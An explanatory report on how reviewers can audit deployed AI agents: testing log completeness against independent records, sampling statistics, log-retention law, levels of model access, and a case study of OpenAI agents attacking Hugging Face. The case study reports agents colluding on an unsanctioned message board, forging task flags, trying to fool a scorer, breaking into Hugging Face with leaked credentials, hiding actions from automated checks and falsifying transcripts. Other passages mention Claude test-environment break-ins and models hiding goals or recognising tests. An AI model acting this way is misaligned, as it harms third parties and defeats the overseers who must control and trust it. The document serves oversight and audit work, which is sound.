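Logs can also lose entries when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls the model had made. Overall, Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, nearly all from SWE-agent. But rejected calls are often what a reviewer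 most wants to see, and nothing in those records indicated that any were missing.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the intact ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the intact ones. Groups of three people, judged by their majority verdict, caught 37% of the alterations. The AI models were much better at identifying the fault in the coding task, which they named correctly in 74% to 91% of runs. A reviewer can therefore get a convincing and even correct explanation from a log without being able to tell whether someone has altered it.

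### Testing the log against an independent record

Dai and colleagues had much more success when they kept a second record outside the harness. Their recorder logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every program the agent started, and every file it changed. They then compared the two records. Entries missing from the harness's log suggested that it was incomplete, while entries that appeared only in that log suggested that they had been made up or edited.

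In the most demanding version of the test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or edited entries raised no false alarms on 84 intact records, and the check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all because of real gaps in SWE-agent's records. An earlier test caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 intact records until the researchers added more exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. Reviewers who try this on an unfamiliar harness will probably see some false alarms at first. All these runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so it is less clear how well the method would work on an agent that runs for days.

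What the outside record captures also matters. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the log received the result, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result. The recorder still caught all 11 cases because it had separately logged how the test program ended. For the retailer, the equivalent would be a harness that reported a $35 refund to the model after paying $350. Their messages would not reveal the discrepancy, so the auditors would need a record of the payment itself.

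The payment processor already keeps an outside record of the retailer's payments. To test for missing entries, the auditors should take each refund in that record and look for it in the agent's log. It is also worth checking the log's entries against the processor's record, which would reveal invented entries but not missing ones, because a missing entry leaves nothing in the log to check.

Suppose the auditors draw 300 refunds at random from the processor's record for March and find all 300 in the agent's log. Let p be the share of refunds missing from the log. The chance that one randomly drawn refund has an entry is 1 − p, so the chance that all 300 do is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5%:

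(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The auditors can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the refunds are missing. This means that if 1% or more were missing, a sample with none missing would turn up at most about one time in 20. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 refunds.

The calculation depends on several assumptions.

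- The processor's record includes every refund the agent paid. If the agent can also issue gift cards or store credit, the auditors need records of those too.
- The auditors can tell the agent's refunds from those that staff issued. A shared account would make this difficult.
- The auditors choose the sample at random, and the company can't influence the choice.
- The company hands over a fixed copy of the log before it learns which refunds the auditors have drawn. Otherwise it could fill the gaps.
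- A match means the same order, amount and time, and each log entry can match only one payment. Without this rule, one entry for $175 could cover both halves of a split refund.

A limit of 1% also means that roughly 300 of the agent's 31,000 or so refunds in March could still be missing from the log. The test is especially weak at detecting short gaps. If logging failed for one hour and refunds arrived evenly through the month, about 0.13% of refunds would be missing, and a sample of 300 would include none of them about two times in three. A sample with no missing refunds therefore supports the claim that the agent logged at least 99% of its refunds, not that it logged all of them, and the auditors should word their conclusion that way.

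If any of the 300 is missing, the formula no longer applies. With one missing, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, but finding out why the entry is missing is more urgent than recalculating the limit, because the agent may have a way of paying refunds that bypasses the log.

For the retailer, a sample may be unnecessary. Both records are electronic, so a computer can compare all 31,000 refunds almost as quickly as 300. Sampling makes more sense for checks that need human effort, such as asking managers whether they gave the approvals recorded under their names.

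Other agents' actions may leave no record with an outside company, such as when an agent reads a customer's file and uses it in a summary. The company that supplies the model may still have copies of the agent's model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and each one matched their own record exactly. The retailer's auditors could ask for the same kind of records if the supplier keeps them. This works less well when an AI company runs agents on its own model, as OpenAI does internally, because the supplier and the operator are the same company. For actions with no outside record at all, reviewers can only report completeness as "undecidable". The company running the agent can fix this for future actions by sending them through a gateway that the agent's team doesn't control.

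### How long companies must keep logs

None of these tests works if the company has already deleted the log. The EU AI Act sets three relevant duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires that a system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection rules, provide otherwise. Article 26 gives a duty to the deployer, the business that uses the system. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this duty in nearly the same terms as the provider's.

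The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all three duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward. A company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether putting a new model in an old agent is such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

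These duties will be of limited help to a reviewer. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to keep its logs. Article 12 also specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For other systems, it describes what the logs should help people do, such as identify risks, so a company could comply without keeping any independent record.

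The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap when a cloud company stores the logs, because the provider and the deployer may each say that they don't control them. The retailer can avoid this argument by specifying in its contracts who keeps each record and how its auditors can get it. IAPP notes that mid-sized companies often have retention policies but can't prove that the policies cover the particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A reviewer can check this on the first day by asking for the complete record of one action from five months ago.

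A six-month retention period may also be too short. Anthropic took about three months to find its models' break-ins, and choosing a reviewer and agreeing on access could easily take up the other three. A mandate should set a longer period for logs of actions that move money or can't be undone, and stop all routine deletion as soon as a review begins.

Lost records are hard to replace. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent produces, so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote each passage. When testers removed all the agents' identifiers, the technique attributed only about 21% to 24% of the output correctly. The alternatives managed at most about 4%, but the technique would still be a poor basis for blaming anyone. It also can't establish whether an agent followed a policy. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had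 to work around gaps in their records too.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a refund contains the customer's message, order and card details. Keeping more of these logs for longer makes a leak more damaging, and data protection law may limit what the company can keep. The company may also consider its instructions to the agent a trade secret.

Reviewers can avoid much of this conflict by asking for records in stages. The completeness test needs only a reference number, an amount and a time for each refund, not names or messages. If 12 refunds are missing from the log, the auditors can then ask for the customers' messages and all other records about those 12. Hashes can also protect some trade secrets. The company gives the auditors a hash of the agent's instructions, and the auditors check that every refund in March was made under instructions with the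 same hash. They need to read the instructions only if a finding depends on the content.

Anthropic has tried a stricter arrangement, in which outside researchers never read the records. In 2026 it let labs at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, design studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that each group's study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions, such as whether Claude pushed back on the user at any point. Claude read the conversations and answered the questions, and a program sorted the open-ended answers into categories. The program dropped any category with too few conversations or users, and Anthropic's staff reviewed the rest. The researchers received only descriptions and counts.

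In some respects these terms are more generous than those OpenAI gave its assessors. Anthropic limited its review of the findings to user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that could help people misuse Claude. The researchers may publish results that are inconvenient for the company. For each group, Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories it reviewed, and it gave reasons. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected its wording had produced misleading categories. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

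The protection reduces accuracy because, as Anthropic acknowledges, errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. In its guidance, Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Claude is also judging conversations with Claude, so it may overlook the same things it missed during those conversations.

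The arrangement suits questions about how common something is. METR, for example, is using it to estimate how much time coding agents save. It is much less useful for investigating a particular agent. The study excluded Anthropic's business customers and everyone who builds products on its models, so it would normally miss a retailer's support agent. Dropping small categories also removes rare events, and a serious failure can be as rare as Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs. The retailer's auditors could use a tool like this to learn how often customers claim that a manager has already approved a refund. They would have to read the transcript to find out whether the agent paid a $350 refund because of one of these claims.

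## Choosing how much access to the model and its training a question needs

A transcript can show that the retailer's agent paid a $350 refund after a customer claimed a manager's approval, but not how often the agent would accept the same claim or whether its training taught it to trust customers. To find out, the auditors have to run the model themselves, and they may have to examine its weights, its activations while it runs, and its training data and code. Companies guard these more closely than logs, so a reviewer should know which kind of access each question needs before asking for any.

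### The three access levels

Evaluators usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, a reviewer can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the calculations in between, and white-box access gives a full view. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) bases three access levels on this distinction. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to work, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

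| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, read its raw chain of thought, run versions from several points in training and versions without safety training, switch off input and output filters | Standing instructions, tools and permissions, broad topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, the company's assertions about its own test results | At least 20 |
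| AL2 | Train the model further on the reviewer's data, change how it picks each word, see the probability it gave each word, see how the filters responded | Settings in live use, connections to tools and data, detailed methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 | Read and change activations, see gradients, train the model further towards any goal the reviewer defines, test the filters separately | Detailed contents of the training data and how the company selected them, design of the harness, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 |

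The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Versions without safety training are useful because they rarely refuse, and a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. Gradients show how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output, which helps a reviewer search for inputs that cause failures.

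Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for much more capable models, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. They consider AL2 feasible for the leading companies today. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known weaknesses. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on any closed model.

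The levels were designed for testing dangerous capabilities before release, and they fit the review of a misbehaving agent less well. Only AL3 includes the harness's design, but a reviewer may be unable to rebuild the agent without knowing how the harness works. AL2 requires no more information about training data than AL1, because Charnock and colleagues found no company that had disclosed more. None of the three levels includes training code. A reviewer should therefore ask for specific items instead of a level. The scheme allows this, since a company can offer different levels of different kinds of access.

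### Matching access to the question

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, METR published the framework *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants an investigation to establish what the agents did and under what conditions, and then whether particular training runs caused it. Investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or use the original test environments, interview staff, and search the training data with classifiers. The most thorough investigations would also include ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see what changes. A reviewer rarely needs all of this to answer a single question.

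**What happened?** Answering this question requires transcripts, independent records and interviews, but no access to the model. The set of transcripts has to be complete, and preparing it for an outsider can reveal problems. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, using an AI agent because there were so many. Anthropic later reported that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which it found in August while assembling records for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

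**Would it happen again?** To find out, the reviewer has to run the same version of the model with the same instructions, tools and settings. The retailer's auditors could restore a conversation to the moment before the bad payment, connect the agent to a dummy payment system and let it continue, repeating the test a few hundred times. If the supplier has switched the old version off, the auditors can only test a successor, which may behave differently.

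A test that finds no problems can also mislead, because some models recognise tests and may behave better in them. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model might suspect it is being tested without saying so in its chain of thought. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, which would let them use "steering". This means changing the model's activations while it runs, for example to weaken its internal signals that it is being tested. Replays of real conversations probably give the model fewer hints than invented ones, so they are a sensible first step for a reviewer without white-box access.

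A reviewer can find out how often an agent misbehaved in the past by counting cases in the logs. To learn how often it would misbehave in a given situation, the reviewer has to replay that situation, many times if the misbehaviour is rare. For example, if an agent splits a refund once in 1,000 attempts, the reviewer needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If the model's next word determines whether it starts a second refund, AL2 lets auditors read the probability of that word directly instead of waiting for it to turn up in a sample. Charnock and colleagues note that such probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer samples. This works best for a single decision. An agent that takes 40 steps, each dependent on the last, can go wrong in too many ways for auditors to add up their probabilities.

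**Why did the model do it?** Sometimes the reviewer only wants to know what triggered the behaviour, and black-box access is enough for that. Suppose the agent split a refund after the payment system returned the message "amount over $200". The reviewer could replay the conversation 200 times with that message and 200 times with "manager approval required". If the agent split the refund 60 times with the first message and five times with the second, the wording of the message is part of the cause.

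It is harder to find out whether the agent misunderstood the limit or knowingly evaded it. The raw chain of thought may settle this if it contains a line such as "the limit blocks this, so I'll pay in two parts". The absence of such a line proves much less. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) points out that a model might be able to hide a misaligned goal without writing it down, especially if training had put pressure on its chain of thought. METR asked Anthropic how much of this pressure there had been. Any reviewer who relies on chains of thought should ask the same question, because training a model not to write incriminating sentences may remove them without changing its behaviour.

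**Did training cause the behavior?** Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, which is covert pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend. Apollo would also examine intermediate versions of the model, its attempts at tasks during training, the rewards it received, the examples it learned from, and how the developer reacted to warning signs.

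For an agent that gets around spending limits, the work could go as follows.

1. An AI model reads the agent's attempts at training tasks and flags those in which it got around a block. This is METR's classifier search, and it shows how common the behaviour was.
2. The reviewer compares the rewards. If attempts that evaded a block scored higher than those that stopped and reported it, training encouraged the behaviour.
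3. The reviewer runs versions saved during training to see when the behaviour appeared. If it was already common before these tasks began, they didn't create it, though they may have strengthened it.
4. The developer retrains the model without the suspect tasks. If the behaviour largely disappears, this is the best evidence that the tasks caused it.

The last step is by far the most expensive. A developer may agree to it only for a smaller model or for one stage of training, and the result may not hold for the original model.

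Apollo will have some of this material in its four months at OpenAI. The first of the four claims it is checking is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion. The terms that thezvi quotes include "selected" models and training checkpoints, "relevant" training data, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. This is the right kind of access for checking that claim, but the words "selected" and "relevant" leave OpenAI a good deal of choice about what Apollo sees.

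Most reviewers of deployed agents will never need this much access. The retailer can stop split refunds by capping the total paid on each order, without knowing why the agent issues them. The model's developer does need to know the cause, because the same training may affect every other customer and the next model. A reasonable test for whether a question justifies this access is whether its answer would change the remedy. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

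### How far data and computing power can replace access

A company that refuses access to a model's internals may offer more queries instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well extra queries make up for less access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied their access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's final answer, through the scores or probabilities behind it, to the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of its internal calculation. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and compute meant the size of the probe.

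In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. The quantity is the gap between two averages:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 answers from each. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a fact about the model's answers, so anyone who collects enough of them can measure it. If the retailer's auditors want to know whether the agent refuses refunds more often to customers with foreign names, they should use their bargaining power to get more queries rather than access to internals.

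The second task was to catch a dishonest company. The auditor sends a query, and the company returns the model's answer to a different input, chosen to give the opposite result and look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

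Probes that saw only the final answers stayed at about 0.5, however much data or compute they had, because a yes-or-no answer carries no trace of the input that produced it. Averaged over the different budgets, adding the raw score behind the answer raised the result by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, closest to the input, added 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model. A company would also find it harder to fake consistent activations across several layers than to fake a single answer.

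In the third task, the probes had to tell lies from honest replies by four large language models. The lies came from a public collection in which a model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they averaged 0.92, so thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they averaged 0.98. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

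How well more data could substitute for access to a model's layers also depended on the model. Probes using only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could make up for the lack of access to layers. A rule about how much access is necessary could therefore be wrong for one model if it was based on tests of another.

With full access and the most training data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies to 0.67 on new ones. When models changed their answers under pressure, one of the new kinds, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often made the drop larger, probably because the probes learned peculiarities of the lies they were trained on. More access also lowered scores on the answers changed under pressure.

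Even a high AUROC can leave a reviewer with many false alarms. Suppose the retailer's agent lies in 1% of its 31,000 refund conversations in March, and a probe catches 90% of the lies but flags 5% of honest conversations. The probe would flag 279 lies and about 1,530 honest conversations, so only around 15% of its flags would be right. The auditors could use it to decide which transcripts to read first, but a flag would be poor evidence for a finding.

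Charnock and colleagues take the stricter view that the different kinds of access generally can't replace one another. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which black-box tests would struggle to find even if the tester had the full training dataset. The experiments suggest that both positions hold for different questions. More data can replace access only when the answers contain the information the reviewer wants, as with the gap between groups.

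Nobody has measured how much additional access helps answer the questions that matter most after an incident. Goyal and colleagues tested no agents, and the levels of access they compared did not extend to weights and training data. They cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered a hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. That exercise is more relevant to the "why" and "did training cause it" questions, but it is only one exercise. Better methods might also get more out of limited access than these probes did.

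### What companies have given reviewers

The largest review so far, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very robust.

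Under the January scheme, this was roughly AL1 access to the models, with unusually good information about their use inside the companies. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information. They could also redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Allowing silent withdrawal is particularly bad for a reviewer because, if one company had left after an alarming result, readers would have seen a report on three companies and learned nothing about the fourth.

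METR's 2025 review of Anthropic relied on a different kind of access. METR checked a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low. It received the unredacted report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an internal safety decision. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the argument's assumptions, then followed up in writing and in interviews. One of its questions was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

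METR agreed with the conclusion but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident. The final version of its review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The review shows that documents and answers can be enough to test a company's argument. They are less suited to finding something the company hasn't noticed, since the company produced nearly all the evidence.

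Anthropic has since granted broader access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October 2026, six METR staff have had company laptops, office space and access to tools broadly like those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish without approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, this is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but may also publish freely, while those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

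By contrast, Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved. The most access a company has given an evaluator is therefore a poor guide to what an investigator will get after an embarrassing incident, unless the company and the investigator have agreed on access beforehand.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to setting a written minimum for access. Companies sign it voluntarily, and it is separate from the European Commission's power to demand access. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code doesn't define what is appropriate in each case. Charnock and colleagues interpret its main requirements as follows.

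- For monitoring after release, evaluators get the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought.
- Where the risk and the test method make it appropriate, evaluators get the model's specification and standing instructions, training data, test sets and past results.
- For most tests of serious risks, 20 business days is an appropriate period.

They conclude that AL1 is the least a signatory can offer. Developers have often offered less. Anthropic gave outside evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The first requirement should be the most useful to reviewers of deployed agents, because it applies after release. But the Code covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so the retailer's auditors cannot use it to demand anything from the retailer.

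### Security, trade secrets and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A model without safeguards could help someone plan a cyberattack, and so could a list of ways around a safety filter. Even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* predicts that rising security requirements will make outside access even harder. That prediction comes from a grantmaker that wants such evaluations to work, rather than from a company defending its own limits on access.

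There are several ways to reduce these risks, and each takes something from the reviewer.

An interface can let reviewers read activations or train a copy of the model while the weights stay on the company's servers. This removes most of the risk of theft, so that risk is a weak reason to refuse all access to internals. But reviewers can perform only the operations the company has built into the interface, and they have to trust the results it returns. The manipulation experiment shows that several layers of activations are easier to trust than an answer alone.

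On-site work protects documents and training data that a company would never send out, but the reviewer has to travel, work without familiar tools and give up some privacy. Recording every file the reviewer opens limits leaks but also reduces privacy. Temporary accounts make it hard to repeat an analysis, because the account may have expired by the time someone challenges the result. The company should therefore preserve the model version, the data and the reviewer's code until any dispute is over.

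A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a reviewer can test a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. It would suit a reviewer who doesn't want the company to learn the test questions. But existing versions need all parties online at the same time, and privacy tools of this kind still handle very large computations poorly. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model or data without revealing them. The reviewer has to know exactly which statement to have proved, so these proofs are of little use for exploring what went wrong.

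Non-disclosure agreements are cheap and familiar, but they can prevent a reviewer who finds a problem from explaining it, which mainly harms the public. They should cover specified secrets, not the reviewer's findings.

The last objection is that reviews take up staff time and delay releases. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms to save negotiation and a single member of staff to handle requests. That person can become a bottleneck, so reviewers should keep the right to contact engineers directly. The objection about delay mostly doesn't apply once an agent is in use, because there is no release to hold up. A slow review also gives the agent more time to repeat the mistake under review.

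The retailer can settle all this most easily when it buys the model. The contract could require the supplier to keep each version available for a year after the agent stops using it, and to let the auditors replay conversations on it without the usual query limits. Neither term would reveal anything about how the supplier built the model. The contract could also require the supplier to investigate the model's training if the auditors can reproduce a serious failure, but the supplier will probably resist this, and a mid-sized retailer may not be able to insist on it.

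## A worked investigation: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, joined them under contract. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their terms, data and mistakes in enough detail to show how each restriction affected what they could conclude.

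### The incident

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a program through one specified vulnerability. The agent proves it got in by retrieving a piece of data called a "flag". Some agents had enough budget to run for days, and OpenAI meant to keep all the agents isolated from one another. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires, which means many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete as specified.

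On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in an internal store of software packages that all the agents could reach. Others found it and replied. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board. Within hours of its creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

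The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how this imaginary scorer worked, so that they could fool it. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle its users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators never learned, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

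When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. It then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### What OpenAI agreed to

METR and OpenAI settled the terms on 29 July, a day after METR published its general framework for such investigations. The inquiry was meant to answer seven questions, including a final one that OpenAI requested.

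| Question | The investigators' answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one |
| What instructions did they have? | An ExploitGym task, to solve only through the specified vulnerability |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the board, looked for ways to fool the scorer, found credentials and broke in |
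| What was their reasoning? | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope but thought it would help the group |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, but rarely and weakly from people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on large projects in which some agents assigned work to others |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat |

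OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because an agent gained administrator access to the package store that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. In practice the inquiry covered about a week, because the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They relied on OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical step between 26 June and 6 July.

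The list of excluded subjects was long:

- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards
- the extent of the security breach
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies
- similar behaviour in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems
- whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour

These exclusions removed most of what would have shown how OpenAI itself behaved. The seven questions are mainly about what the agents did, and an investigator could answer all of them fully without learning whether anyone at OpenAI had ignored a warning.

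METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises. They couldn't search its systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had in its later agreement with Apollo. The investigators had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms in outline. They state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The exceptions include some context on how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the report paraphrases many of the others.

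### How more transcripts changed the findings

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 selected transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or what was missing.

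On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to carry on without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI took the second, quicker option and invited them back on 5 and 6 August to work on the roughly 285 transcripts they already had. It explained that it had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities the agents used.

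This way of choosing transcripts missed most of the attack. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and could match only three of the 15 to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and matched six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, matched 25%, and estimated that the investigators' transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The sample of 15 was enough to show that most of the evidence was missing, though it was too small to distinguish a match rate of 20% from one of 40%.

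The investigators named this as a limitation in their second report, on 7 August. Five days later, OpenAI invited them back to examine a more complete set of data. They had asked for broader data before, and OpenAI had declined to wait for it, so the prospect of them publishing the limitation probably influenced OpenAI more than their request did.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple text search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these, and the combined total was about 1,300. An outsider can check a selection rule like this text search, whereas selecting by relevance depends on what the person choosing already believes happened. The retailer's auditors should ask for every conversation in March that ended in a payment, not for the ones the support team considers suspicious.

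The larger set of transcripts corrected some basic misunderstandings. The word "PHASEONE" appeared all over the board, and the investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually part of the names of two agents. One had started the board, and the other had later assigned work to hundreds of other agents. After the second visit, the investigators had still been very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With nearly all the transcripts, they could see who had written and read each message, which let them work out the order of the large projects. They also discovered that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests.

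### Tracing 100 messages

To estimate how much the final set covered, the investigators again drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others it found only the agent that had probably written the message, and it couldn't trace the remaining one.

This is the completeness test from the retailer's refunds, with messages in place of payments. With one failure in 100, the upper limit on the share of messages from missing agents is the p that solves

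(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.047. The sample therefore supports saying that agents in the set wrote at least 95% of the messages. Wijk and colleagues say "well over 95%", which is their best estimate rather than something the sample establishes by itself.

Many of the transcripts were incomplete, either because a reset of the agent's computing environment had left a gap or because they broke off early. The investigators therefore estimated that they had captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, which is consistent with the 93 exact matches out of 100. That result is also compatible with coverage as low as about 87%. A separate calculation, based on how long the resets lasted, suggested that about 3% to 4% of the agents' activity was missing because of them.

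The test measures coverage of one message board, but agents also communicated elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package store. They found the estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both records.

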